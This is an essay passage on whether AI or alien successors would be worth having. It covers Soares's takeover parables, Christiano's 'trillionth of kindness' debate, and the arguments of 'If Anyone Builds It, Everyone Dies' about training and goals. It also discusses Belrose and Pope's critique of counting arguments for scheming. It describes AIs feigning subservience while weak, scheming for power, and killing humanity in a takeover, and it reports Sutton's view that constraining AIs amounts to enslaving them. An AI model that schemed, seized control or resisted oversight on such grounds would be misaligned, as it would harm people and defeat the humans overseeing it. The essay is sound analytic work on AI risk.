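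Many readers preferred the Superhappies' deal, though nobody counted them. One would have taken it partly because the Superhappies might find another route to humanity anyway. Another thought that killing billions of people to prevent a merger was how supervillains behave. Several pointed out that the story's human society is no moral model, since Yudkowsky wrote it as having legalized rape, to the horror of its oldest members. A commenter in *Moral Truth in Fiction* preferred the Superhappy ending and said the story had strengthened that preference.

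All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* argues that Yudkowsky undermined his own message. People dislike wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, because they imagine someone who lies there and does nothing else. But the Superhappies have friends, make new things and explore the galaxy, and they crossed space hoping to meet someone. A reader who wanted a conscious, varied and affectionate successor could reasonably conclude that the Superhappies qualify.

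Hanson (2009), an economist who founded the blog on which the story first appeared, objected to the whole method. He wrote that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, so a good writer can shift them by choosing which dilemmas to present and in what order. He saw no reason to think that Yudkowsky's choices led to better beliefs than another novelist's would, and preferred explicit arguments from philosophers. One reader of the novella had the same worry after agreeing with Yudkowsky more than before, and took this as a sign of manipulation.

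I think Hanson is right that we can't learn from the story which ending is better. Some readers moved towards Yudkowsky's view after reading it, and others moved away. Readers' judgments also depend heavily on the details. If the Superhappies had asked only for an end to pain, and left infants out of it, more people might have accepted. Hardly anybody would have called the destruction of Huygens villainous if nobody had lived there.

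Still, the story is a counterexample to the idea that any civilization with empathy, fairness and conscious members would be acceptable to every other. Akon had hoped this was true, and he complains bitterly that all three species have empathy and a sense of fairness, which only makes them able to horrify one another. The split among readers also shows, though Yudkowsky may not have intended it, that people who all reject a future of paperclips can disagree completely about a successor that is kind to them and wants to change them.

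### Can aliens stand in for AI?

The novella has no artificial minds. In his opening note, Yudkowsky calls it an "impossible outcome" in which AI never worked. Both alien species evolved, and their members have parents, children and a long history of living in groups. Before using them to think about an AI successor, we need a reason to believe a trained machine would resemble them.

Soares thinks it would not. In a 2022 essay written with help from Rob Bensinger, he recommends *Three Worlds Collide* for its genuinely strange aliens and compares several ways the future could go. He sorts the outcomes into seven grades, from "strong utopia" to "strong dystopia", and calls his probabilities off-the-cuff. To compare values fairly, he imagines each species getting what it would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.

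He ranks humans with well-aimed superintelligence highest, followed by humans who never build it, a randomly chosen alien species, and a misaligned AI. He expects a large drop in value at every step. He thinks most alien futures would be "pretty good" or "meh" by human standards, and on the whole much better than an empty universe. A misaligned AI would by default produce a "valueless wasteland". He gives strong dystopia, in which something actively works against everything humans value, less than a 0.5% chance in every scenario.

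If humanity never builds superintelligence, he gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually overpower us, a 30% chance that an AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that we keep control of our part of the universe. He also guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, so he does not think the problem is unique to humans.

Soares ranks aliens above AI because of how each gets its values. Natural selection shaped both us and them, under pressures probably similar in some ways, so some of their goals should be at least vaguely recognizable. The Babyeaters, for example, needed to live in groups and ended up with honour and friendship. Soares doubts that anything like present training methods would leave an AI with much in common with us, and he expects its future to be simpler and more uniform. He says silicon minds are not inherently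 worse than biological ones.

Sharing some of our values can also make a mind more dangerous. A paperclip maximizer has no interest in suffering, so it has no reason to cause it deliberately. The Babyeaters care about children, sacrifice and loyalty, yet many people would think the society they have built on these values worse than a galaxy of paperclips. Soares thinks the worst futures, like the best, are likely to come from conscious aliens, and that a random alien world might even turn out worse than a random AI's. He guesses that the overlap between alien values and ours does more good than harm on average, and that aliens whose future would be worse than nothing are fairly rare. If so, the crew in Yudkowsky's story met unusually bad aliens. Soares is less hopeful that typical aliens would be kind to us.

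Much also depends on whether aliens are conscious. Soares puts the odds at between two and three to one that few advanced alien species are, provided his picture of the mind has no huge mistakes. He allows a one-in-four chance that it does. To show that great power doesn't require awareness, he imagines a time machine that performs a random series of actions, then resets the universe unless the result is full of paperclips. The machine never thinks, yet the only history that remains is one in which the paperclips get made. Nobody could build this machine, so the example shows only that effectiveness without experience is possible in principle, not how often evolution produces it. Given his octopus example, Barnett would expect consciousness to be much more common.

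The most common kind of alien in Soares's view would therefore be unlike anyone in the novella. It would be unconscious but have a rich history, a strange culture and interesting things to say. He suspects that people would, on reflection, be glad to have such neighbours. Barnett's paperclip makers, by contrast, have plenty of feeling but almost nothing to talk about. Someone who prefers Soares's aliens to them must think that a civilization can be worth having even if nobody in it enjoys it.

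A commenter objected that the essay had built its answer into its categories, since "misaligned AI" will of course come out badly if it means AI that doesn't do what we ideally want. Another participant replied that the definition doesn't determine how badly, because an AI could depart from what we want slightly or completely. This participant would call an AI that did what people wanted without any effort on their part "aligned by default" and leave it out of the category. That definition is sensible, but it means the low score for misaligned AI can't by itself show that AI in general would make a worse successor than aliens. We would also need to know how often training produces misaligned AI.

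The case for preferring aliens to AI also depends on which has more in common with us. Evolved aliens would probably have had to find food and raise young, but they would never have read any human writing. A language model has no childhood or tribe, but it is pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about how people think they ought to treat one another.

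## The ant queen and the puppet shows: stories aimed at cosmopolitans

In a short 2023 essay, Soares imagined aliens less sociable than the Superhappies, who crossed space hoping to meet someone. He wrote it for people who already think strange minds can matter and who suspect anyone worried about AI of wanting to keep the future for humans. He tells them he shares their hopes and would count it as a win if the future were full of artificial and alien minds having fun in ways he might struggle to understand. But he doesn't expect such a future to arrive by default, and he uses two parables to explain why.

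### The ant queen

Life from Earth has spread to the stars and is enjoying itself when it meets the Ant Queen's Horde. The humans greet the drones warmly as fellow sentient beings. The drones reply that they would like to kill the humans and use their resources, but the humans are too strong, so the drones offer to trade instead.

The humans assume there has been a misunderstanding. They remember a story about aliens who seemed vicious but turned out to value life, and hope these aliens are the same. The drones explain, for a fee, that only the queen is sentient, and that they want the humans dead so that she can have what the humans own. The humans ask whether sentient beings don't all respect one another's wishes in the end, and the drones reply that this is a human idea.

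Soares argues against the hope that every sufficiently clever mind will respect other minds. The cosmopolitan dream is about others, he writes, but "it's written in our hearts; it's not written in the stars". The queen knows that humans have feelings and doesn't care about them. She is conscious, so a cosmopolitan has some reason to wish her well, but that does nothing to make her wish the cosmopolitan well in return.

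He separates this dream from ordinary tastes. He prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate and doesn't care whether an AI agrees. But he also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and aliens to have whatever satisfies aliens, and he wants an AI to share that wish. He suspects that people who call him biased towards humans think he is defending tastes like his preference for vanilla. When they tell him that AIs will come to have good values of their own, he takes them to be predicting that machines will automatically adopt the inclusive wish, which is a particular human ideal.

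A single unfriendly queen is enough to refute the rule that all minds respect other minds, but she is no evidence of how common such minds are. Some readers thought inclusive values might be fairly common. One suggested that humans became cosmopolitan because they evolved among others whom they benefited from helping, so training AIs in groups that reward cooperation could have a similar effect. Another imagined an AI made of many specialists that compete and bargain, and eventually come to value their plurality for its own sake. This reader thought that if this were the easiest way to build a powerful AI, making it cosmopolitan would take almost no extra effort. But the members of such a coalition might respect only one another, just as ants cooperate within their own colony.

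The meeting also ends peacefully only because the humans are strong. The drones would have had no reason to trade with a weaker species, and anyone facing a superintelligence should expect to be the weaker party.

### Puppet shows that nobody watches

In the other parable, two AI engineers talk while one of them turns up the computing power on a system that predicts the next word. The first doubts that the AI will be monomaniacal. The second says that humans must look monomaniacal to a machine that wants titanium cubes, because people hope to fill galaxy after galaxy with flourishing civilizations and never think of sparing one for cubes. The first then suggests that the real doubt may be whether the AI's values will be simple, and that complex values would be good news for anyone who values complexity.

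Then an egg timer dings, and the system becomes superintelligent. It burns all life on Earth, including humans, for fuel and strips the Sun of its hydrogen. It spreads at close to the speed of light and takes apart other stars, killing the young alien civilizations around them. With these resources it builds puppet shows, in which roughly human-shaped figures perform strange, exaggerated dances. The dances satisfy drives that the AI picked up in training.

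Nobody watches the puppet shows. The AI never had feelings, and it had itself dismantled long ago because keeping itself around was not the most efficient way to get more shows. The machines that replaced it feel nothing either. But the puppets never repeat an utterance, and Soares ends by asking whether this makes the story a very happy one.

He and Yudkowsky reprinted the parable, "lightly edited" and without the ant queen, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* in 2025. The reprint replaces the original's squiggle maximizer with a titanium cube maximizer. The change makes sense for a general audience, because anyone can picture a titanium cube, while explaining a squiggle requires the history of the paperclip story.

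The exchange about cubes is a reply to people who think the trouble with the paperclip maximizer is its single goal. Whether a mind seems monomaniacal depends on the observer. A cube maximizer divides the universe into cubes and everything else, so it can't appreciate the difference between an opera and a football match. Likewise, an AI might have thousands of interests and never devote a galaxy to any of ours.

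Soares mainly argues against the hope that complex goals are enough. In one technical sense, something is complex if no short description would let you reproduce it. The puppets' speech is complex in this sense because it reacts to tiny details of their surroundings, so a full record of it would be enormously long. But this complexity gives nobody a reason to want the speech.

Some readers took the egg timer as a prediction of a sudden takeover. Soares later called it a caricature, meant to be so blatant that nobody would take it for a claim about speed. One reader still objected that a system trained only to predict text would not know how to take over the world, and that the ability to act on goals would not arrive all at once. The same reader disliked the tone, asked an AI model to rewrite the parable, and posted roughly the seventh attempt. In that version, the engineers have names and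 the AI has "a single goal", which is to perform as many computations as it can. The rewrite thus returned to the paperclip maximizer, the story Soares was trying to get away from.

### What happens if the goal is as strange as ours?

Christiano, who had warned in 2018 against trusting AI descendants too readily, replied in the comments. He thought it was trivially true that cosmopolitan values don't arise automatically, but he didn't think Soares understood his opponents. Soares had named Sutton and Hanson as people who assume that whatever clever AIs decide to do will be good. Soares added that he would be much keener to speed up AI development if he believed that AIs would naturally have broad, inclusive values. He asked Christiano to put the opposing view in his own words. He also thought it more likely than not that Sutton would endorse a version that assumed cosmopolitan values appeal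 to every mind.

Christiano's version doesn't assume that. Its premise is that humans and AIs will probably want different things, and that from a human point of view it would be better if humans got their way. But people should not make enormous sacrifices to ensure this, or keep AIs as slaves forever, because they would not want to be treated like that if the positions were reversed. The argument is also that people have benefited from earlier changes in values, which their ancestors might have preferred to prevent.

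He granted that picturing a sterile future, such as a galaxy of paperclips, can undermine this generous attitude. But he thought it does so only if one assumes that whatever AIs bring about will be sterile, which he considered wildly unrealistic. He imagined instead that "paperclip" stands for something bizarre that means nothing to humans, but comes from "the same barrel" of varied desires as human wants because some process of selection produced both. In that case, the intuition "loses all force", and he again felt that people should not treat the AI badly.

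Soares thought this was a good summary of the opposing view, probably better than he would have written himself. He replied that he had written the puppet shows for exactly this case. Their maker also got a jumble of odd drives from a selection process, and the result is still desolate.

The parable didn't persuade Christiano, who thought any force it had came from two other features. The AI's values still sound silly and simple, which he took to be mostly deliberate exaggeration, and the AI kills everyone along the way.

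Both criticisms are fair. Soares calls the puppets "mockeries" and their galaxies "bleak and desolate" before readers can form their own opinion, and an unfriendly observer could describe ballet in much the same way. The burning children would turn readers against any art form. But both features are easy to change. Suppose the AI takes only lifeless galaxies, too far away for anyone ever to visit, and its plays are as good as Shakespeare's. Many people would still think the galaxies had been wasted, because nobody is there to see the plays or even to enjoy making them. Christiano's list leaves out this absence, which seems to account for much of the remaining reaction.

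Soares cares a great deal about whether anyone is in the audience. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that he would be "stoked" if people created AIs that could make the difference between an empty gallery and one with a visitor in it. Yet the year before, he suggested that people would be glad to have unconscious alien neighbours if those aliens had a rich culture and interesting things to say. The two views are consistent if the neighbours' art is worth having partly because somebody can appreciate it. Nobody can appreciate the puppet shows, because the AI has killed everyone who might have.

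The missing audience also matters to Christiano's argument. Asking how you would like to be treated if the positions were reversed makes sense only if there is somebody in the other position. Nobody could have been the puppet-maker, because it has no experiences. So the appeal to fairness needs an AI that is conscious, or that deserves consideration for some other reason, and Soares stipulates one that isn't. If the AI loved its shows, the parable would be a much weaker reply to Christiano. Christiano's phrase "loses all force" is too strong, but the parable does not address the case he had in mind, an AI with a goal as worthwhile as ours.

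Most of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Christiano thinks an analogy between the processes that shape human and AI values would make the case for generosity much stronger, and he complained that Soares had not engaged with it. The parable can't show whether the analogy is good, because Soares chose the drives that his AI would pick up.

Another commenter complained that Soares was arguing against a weak version of the opposing view. The commenter agreed that giving an AI cosmopolitan values probably takes some effort, but thought it hard to rule out that it takes very little. Soares answered that he was claiming only that it takes some effort, and that how much is a separate question.

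### What Sutton told Christiano

By Christiano's account, Sutton agreed when asked that, all else being equal, it would be better to hand over to human uploads (human minds copied into computers) than to powerful AI. But Sutton thought safety researchers were really proposing an attempted slave society as the alternative to a handover, rather than a few decades of slower progress, and he found this morally horrifying. He was willing to lose something by handing the universe to AIs because he thought that alternative was worse. Christiano wondered whether Sutton also thought stagnation was much worse than a handover, but hadn't heard his view.

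This account is secondhand and from memory, but it fits what Sutton has said about slaves and adversaries. If it is accurate, the ant queen parable doesn't answer him, because he can agree that she would never love us back and still think it wrong to build enslaved minds. Soares and Yudkowsky's answer is that people can decline to build superintelligence for now, and then nobody is enslaved. Sutton would presumably reply that somebody will build it anyway.

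### A millionth part of kindness

The fate of the humans in the puppet parable started a longer argument. Christiano mainly objected to the idea that an AI in charge would care so little about people that it would burn them for fuel. He put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%, and thought a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it didn't. But he thought Soares and Yudkowsky had no good reason to be so much more certain that people would die.

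His argument depends on kindness, which he defines narrowly as helping existing weaker agents get what they want, if only a little. A kind person wants the actual cows to get what cows want, whereas someone who merely likes how cows look might be happier with improved cow-shaped objects. Joe Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* describes much the same quality, which he calls niceness, as a direct response to other agents' preferences. If aliens don't want to die, that alone is some reason not to kill them, though other reasons may outweigh it.

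Christiano thought it safe to say that humans would collectively give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. Donations to animal charities support his claim. The world economy produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is roughly $100 million, and the largest animal charities each raise more than that. A trillionth would be about $100 a year. Christiano read Soares and Yudkowsky as 90% confident that an AI would fall below a trillionth. On that reading, they expect AI to be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has studied.

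Several people thought he was flattering humanity. One commenter pointed out that people spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs than on protecting animals, so a little kindness is no comfort if it conflicts with a larger interest. Another said they would spend a large fraction of their resources to end factory farming but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens.

These objections limit Christiano's argument without refuting it. His argument concerns cases where the stronger party gains very little by killing. People kill cows because they want beef, and few would kill them if they gained nothing by it. This distinction doesn't help farm animals, but it might matter a great deal to humans if an AI could get nearly everything it wanted without harming them.

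### How much can one species tell us?

Christiano's case for expecting a little kindness in AIs starts from the fact that it turned up in humans. One example sounds like weak evidence, but it can be surprisingly strong. Suppose kindness appears either in half of all intelligent species or in one in 100,000, and someone gives the first possibility only a 1% chance. Then they examine one species at random and find that it is kind. The odds in favour of "half" become

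(0.01 × 0.5) : (0.99 × 0.00001),

which is about 500 to 1. The sceptic should now be more than 99% sure that kindness is common.

This works only if the species was chosen at random. An archer can look accurate by painting the target around wherever the arrow landed, and a species that is proud of its kindness might be doing the same. Christiano replies that any evolved species building a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill them or be kind, and that humans didn't pick the question because they happen to be kind. He agrees that the criticism would be sound if people had argued that AIs will probably like art because humans do.

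The harder problem is that AIs don't come from the same source as species. Someone could accept the calculation and believe that many aliens are kind, but still think that trained machines never are. Yudkowsky's view is similar. In Christiano's summary of it, aliens have perhaps a 5% chance of being nice, and machines built by present methods have almost none. Yudkowsky bases this on a list of about ten accidents that made humans kind. Humans needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship. Their neighbours were usually allies. They understood other people through empathy, and they came to believe in religion and objective morality for reasons that might not recur elsewhere. Evolution also had little time to work on them after they became clever enough to replace kind habits with calculation.

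Christiano thinks the list supports the opposite conclusion, because it's hard to maintain that kindness is weird after naming five ways to get it. Which conclusion is right depends largely on whether kindness requires all of the accidents or only one. Suppose there are ten, and each independently has an even chance of happening to any given species. If kindness requires all ten, only one species in 1,024 will have it, but if any one of them produces a little kindness, all but one in 1,024 will have some.

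The essay *niceness is unnatural* supports the more pessimistic reading. It treats human niceness as a set of detailed features, including empathy that depends on human quirks, and predicts that a very different mind would end up with different details that people wouldn't recognize as nice. It also warns that power might corrupt such a mind in a way nobody knew to guard against. One critic agreed that accidents of human ancestry had shaped human niceness but thought they no longer mattered, because anyone trying to reproduce it could copy the design of the human mind without repeating its history.

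Christiano is probably right about small amounts, because an imperfect kind of niceness could still be worth a trillionth. He also expects a mind with many separate preferences to be more likely to be a little kind. If a mind has 1,000 unrelated preferences of equal strength, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be. But if each has a one-in-a-billion chance, the chance of at least one is only about one in a million. Someone who thinks kindness is as unlikely a preference as any particular squiggle can therefore accept the formula and stay pessimistic. The preferences may also not be independent, since one feature of training could remove kindness from all of them.

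Christiano lists several possible sources of kindness that AIs have of their own. They learn by closely imitating humans, many of whom are kind. Their trainers expect them to appear kind, and training usually rewards them for being kind to people. He thought this could leave the odds of kindness at around 50%, or even somewhat lower, but that a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

He found only the last of Yudkowsky's accidents compelling as an argument against machines. Evolution did most of its work on humans while they were still fairly dim, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Kindness should eventually disappear if it is a handicap in that training, but otherwise there is no pressure to remove it. Another commenter worried about competition after training, because AIs that use resources to help humans could be outcompeted by those that don't, and the smallest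 amounts of kindness would be the easiest to lose.

### Kind in what way?

Soares accepted part of the argument. He said that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling the preferences of weak agents in precisely the right way, there was a decent chance that people alive today would have an enjoyable future. He called this property "pseudokindness", because "kindness" made it sound better than it was. He doubted that an AI would fulfill those preferences in the right way.

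He gave several examples of how it could go wrong. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, leaving only the most careful people alive and well. It might meet a baby and have to decide whether satisfying the baby's preferences includes letting it grow up. Teenagers often have foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they could. Adults with inconsistent preferences could agree to every step of a long series of changes and end up in a situation they would have hated at the start.

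He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but if the same money could help them grow wiser and learn the meaning of friendship, he would rather spend it on that. He expected most people who met a young alien species to be similarly tempted to improve it. A trillionth of a mind's resources is very little to give up, but the mind won't use even that to give people what they want if it would rather use it for something close to that.

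Christiano thought ordinary kindness was more robust. If some creatures hated the help they were given, most people would ask what was wrong and try something else. He imagined a weaker species discussing the humans who were about to arrive. One creature hopes the humans will leave its species alone with a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure the humans will have strong opinions about how to reform them, and that the reforms will be about as bad as murder. Christiano thought the first creature was more reasonable, because people who try to respect others usually value autonomy too. Another participant asked why a helper who was afraid of making things worse wouldn't leave the creatures alone.

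Oliver Habryka, who also joined the discussion, expected kindness to change beyond recognition as a mind reflected on it. He said modern people do nothing for the gods in the sky, yet don't feel they have abandoned their values, because they no longer think in terms of gods. A superintelligence might likewise decide that "existing agents" was a confused category, and care instead about some idealized being that humans hardly resemble. When someone objected that minds which cared about others would not knowingly choose a way of thinking that led to a horrifying outcome, Habryka answered that the outcome would horrify him but not those minds.

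Christiano did not believe that humans would discard 99% of their kindness to existing beings if they thought for long enough. Greenblatt agreed. He said he might let his own copies go if something better could use the resources, but he would still want to keep alive people who preferred not to die. Nobody has tested what long reflection would do to human values, and the participants disagree about it nearly as much as they disagree about machines.

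The discussion moved Soares somewhat towards the view that a randomly chosen unfriendly AI would keep people around and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought the argument supported at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of this. He was also partly persuaded that it could be misleading to predict everyone's death without mentioning that an AI might store people's minds and run them later. Yudkowsky said he sometimes mentions the possibility of being stored and sold to aliens a billion years later.

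One participant thought death might be preferable to survival under those conditions. They asked why an AI that had picked up a trillionth part of kindness from humans wouldn't also pick up a trillionth part of cruelty, such as enjoying power over others. They also feared that readers would take Christiano's 50% to mean an even chance of extinction or a small utopia. Christiano agreed that an AI might have opinions about humans that conflicted with their own, but he considered spite less likely in trained machines than in evolved animals because he couldn't see what an AI would gain from it in training.

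*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the 2025 supplement, answers the same question with "Not in the way that matters." AIs could have slightly human-like preferences in many ways, most of which would not give humanity a slightly nice future. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, just as a confidence trickster may tell the truth in nearly every conversation and still not intend to return the money. This is a good reason not to infer kindness directly from behaviour, but it doesn't show that the kindness is absent.

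### What it would cost to spare the Earth

A trillionth part of kindness protects people only if sparing them takes no more than a trillionth of the AI's resources. The Earth's mass is about three millionths of the Sun's, and the Sun makes up nearly all the mass of the solar system. If an AI counted only the solar system's matter, sparing the Earth would mean giving up about three million times as much as its kindness covered. Even a millionth part of kindness would cover only a third of the planet.

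The result is very different for an AI that expects to own a galaxy. If the galaxy has as much usable matter as 100 billion suns, a trillionth of it is a tenth of the Sun's mass, or about 33,000 Earths.

An AI might care more about sunlight, or about getting started quickly, than about the Earth's matter. One commenter estimated that leaving the Earth alone might delay the AI's expansion by only a month, because it could build its first machines from the Moon, Mercury and the asteroids. Christiano thought that sounded about right.

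| What the AI gives up | Share of the total | Compared with a trillionth |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's matter, out of the solar system | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 million times as much |
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth, out of all the Sun's light | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 450 times as much |
| One month, out of a project lasting ten billion years | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 8 times as much |
| The Earth's matter, out of a galaxy of 100 billion suns | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 33,000 times less |

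For an AI that could claim a galaxy, then, the main loss is the delay. An AI that gave kindness a trillionth of its weight would accept only about an eighth of that loss, while one that gave it a billionth would accept a loss more than a hundred times as large. This roughly matches Christiano's view that at a trillionth it matters whether an AI keeps people alive or only stores copies of them, while at a billionth he didn't think anyone had to die. Storing copies would reduce the loss, but Soares reports that most people he meets don't regard an upload as themselves.

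The calculation also assumes a patient AI. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of all it hoped to achieve by nearly 1%, and accepting that delay would require it to be about as generous as a person who gives 1% of their income to charity. It would also have to make this sacrifice at the beginning, when the Earth is a large part of what it controls and it has not yet expanded into the galaxy.

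Even an AI that did this might not be a successor worth having. Christiano distinguished how an AI treats people from the wider question of cosmopolitan values. The puppet-maker could leave the Earth and every other inhabited world untouched and still fill the rest of the universe with its shows, although the inhabitants of those worlds would be there to watch them.

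## The nest builders: can training tell us what a mind will want?

Soares could give the puppet-maker any drives he liked because he was writing a story. To persuade people not to build superintelligence, he and Yudkowsky also need a reason to expect real training to produce equally strange drives. They offer one in chapter 5 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which opens with a story about intelligent aliens who care a great deal about the exact number of stones in their nests.

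The correct numbers seem to be primes, as with the Pebblesorters of 2008. But Yudkowsky told the pebble story to show that a clever mind could know what people call good and not want it, while the nest story leads to a claim about odds, in a passage that a reader quotes in *IABIED Misc Discussion Thread* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares write that most alien species, if they evolved in roughly the usual way, would probably not choose a civilization in which every home held a large prime number of stones, because there are too many other things to want. They compare this to predicting that your next lottery ticket will lose, and say it is "an easy call".

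They likewise predict that most powerful AIs built by anything like present methods "would not choose to build a future full of happy, free people". A nest builder presumably cares about correct nests as much as we care about happiness and freedom, and would be just as disappointed to meet a species that didn't care whether nests were correct.

The two authors also don't expect an AI to enjoy itself once people are gone. They think a machine could feel joy if its makers carefully gave it that ability, but that otherwise it is no more likely to end up joyful than to insist on correct nests.

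Reviewers disagreed about the book's parables. Transformer's *Book Review* called them often effective but needlessly self-referential, while Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained of examples that "don't quite make sense". The nest comparison makes sense, but its claims about aliens and AIs need different evidence, because developers are trying to make AIs care about people, while nobody is trying to make distant aliens fond of prime numbers. The odds that AIs will care about people therefore depend on how well developers can make them do so.

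### Ice cream, sucralose and a red barn

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their case for pessimism with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who got enough calories, and a liking for sweet and fatty food helped them do so. Their descendants invented ice cream, which would have been very hard to predict from human dietary needs. They also invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no calories, and contraception, which allows sex without offspring. Both inventions let people keep what they liked without the result that had led natural selection to favour the liking.

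In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson quotes the book's warning that an AI may act subservient while it is "young and dumb" and later invent "its own sucralose version of subservience". For example, if training leaves an AI with a liking for satisfied requests, it might, with enough power, generate trillions of trivial requests and satisfy them all without involving any people.

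A page of the book's online supplement gives a more everyday example. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red might have come to like bright colours, smooth movements of its arm, its owner's approving looks or, most likely, some mixture of these, without caring about red barns. As long as it has a barn, a brush and an owner watching, any of these preferences would lead it to paint the barn red, but if it became much more capable, they could lead it to do very different things.

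### Exploring without curiosity

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to investigate things but see no reason why it would have to enjoy doing so. A more hopeful reader might expect some human traits to turn up in any successful mind because they are useful. Curiosity is a good candidate, since a mind that never investigated anything would miss a great deal.

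They consider someone who notices an odd patch of ground, digs it up for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. A mind without curiosity could also find the treasure, even though it couldn't know in advance that this patch hid any. It could learn from past cases that investigating oddities is sometimes worthwhile, and set aside time for it. Suppose digging takes an hour, and one odd patch in a thousand hides something worth 5,000 hours of work. The average gain is five hours, so the mind should dig. If only one patch in 10,000 hides anything, the average gain is half an hour, so it shouldn't. Decision theorists call this kind of estimate the value of information.

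Such a mind would have no reason to add the enjoyment. People open car doors because they want to get in and out of cars, and few would take a pill that made opening the door delightful, since they might then keep opening and closing it instead of going anywhere. The text makes a similar argument about happiness. An AI that wants titanium cubes might foresee that it would be happy if it pursued happiness instead, but like Biko's AI it would keep its goal.

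This is a good answer to people who think that a useful feeling must appear in every clever mind. It shows that a mind without curiosity would not choose to acquire it, but training could still produce curiosity, as evolution did in humans. If an AI did come to love discovery for its own sake, the reasoning about titanium cubes implies that it would want to protect that love.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They expect the result to look unlike human curiosity, and think many AIs would replace it with a more efficient calculation. But they add that an AI would have reason to do this only if it didn't prefer to do things the emotional way. The argument therefore still depends on which preferences training gives the AI in the first place.

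### The missing premise

Written out in full, the inference from training to goals looks like this:

1. Many different goals would lead an AI to behave well in training.
2. Only a few of those goals would lead it to build a future full of happy, free people once it had the power to do something else.
3. Training does not favour those few goals over the rest.
4. So an AI that behaved well in training probably would not want such a future.

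The premise that training does not favour the few is easy to miss because it is built into the lottery comparison. Lottery organisers make sure that every ticket has the same chance, but nobody has arranged anything similar for the goals of AIs.

The premise matters enormously. Let G be the number of good goals that fit the training, B the number of other goals that fit it, and k how many times likelier training is to produce any particular good goal than any particular other one. The chance of a good goal is then

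kG / (kG + B).

Suppose a million goals fit the training and ten of them are good. Let k be how many times likelier training is to produce a given good goal than a given bad one. If all the goals are equally likely, k is 1 and the chance of getting a good one is one in 100,000. If k is 1,000, the chance is about 1%, and if k is a million, it is about 91%. Counting goals can at best give us G and B, the numbers of good and bad goals. Even if the vast majority are bad, we can't estimate the chance of getting a good one without knowing something about k.

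The reader who quoted the nest passage made this point without the algebra. A small target is easier to miss than a large one, which is some reason to worry but not enough to conclude that AI developers will miss. Another participant called drawing that conclusion the "random potshot" fallacy.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that k is not large. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they contrast an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose stranger drives merely happen to make it helpful under normal conditions. Rewarding helpful behaviour in typical cases would not distinguish between the two, because both would act helpfully. Only unusual cases could, and Yudkowsky and Soares find current models' behaviour in such cases worrying.

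This is a fair reason to doubt that good behaviour proves good goals, but it doesn't show that training is equally likely to produce either kind of AI. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, accepts most of the book's warnings about how dangerous a superintelligence would be. But it points out that an AI asked for 2 + 2 will answer four every time. Developers can evidently train some things reliably. The reviewer was unsure before reading the book whether developers could shape an AI's wants well enough to keep people alive, and was still unsure afterwards.

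### Why networks don't just memorize

Belrose and Pope had already attacked this style of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were replying to Carlsmith's report on "scheming", where an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power to pursue its own. Carlsmith had argued that an AI with almost any long-term goal might scheme, whereas an AI that behaved well without scheming would need fairly specific goals. By this argument, training should tend to produce schemers, other things equal.

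Belrose and Pope answered with a parody about overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but gives bad answers to everything else. Their example is a network trained on only 992 problems to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these assignments get all 992 training problems right, and nearly all of those do very badly on the remaining problems. If we went by counting, we would expect the trained network to do very badly on them too, but in the actual experiment, networks learned to solve problems they had never seen.

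Tom Goldstein and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that networks can't reach bad solutions. They rewarded networks for failing on unseen examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than guessing on the rest. Ordinary training somehow avoids these bad networks, even though they are often very similar, number for number, to the good ones it finds.

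Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all outcomes as equally likely unless we have reason not to. The rule works for dice because people make dice so that each side is equally likely to come up. Applied to anything else, it can give any event a 50% chance, since the event either happens or doesn't. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming would arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

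The parody refutes the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data, but it doesn't show which goals are more likely. A commenter, apparently the researcher Steven Byrnes, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, and a simple rule corresponds to many more settings of those numbers than a complicated one. In a network with 20 switches, for example, a simple rule might depend on only five. The other 15 could be in any position, so 32,768 settings would produce that rule, while only one would produce a rule that depends on all 20. If we count settings, we should expect the network to learn addition, because addition is much simpler than a list of millions of wrong answers.

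Simplicity may not help with goals. The correct way to add is a short rule, but "build a future full of happy, free people" is not an obviously simple goal, and the simplest goal would almost certainly be a terrible one. The same commenter thought that once an AI was clever enough, its performance in training could not narrow down its possible goals either, because an AI with nearly any goal might see that giving the right answers now would let it pursue that goal later. But the commenter conceded that if AIs can't scheme in this way, counting arguments provide negligible evidence for disaster.

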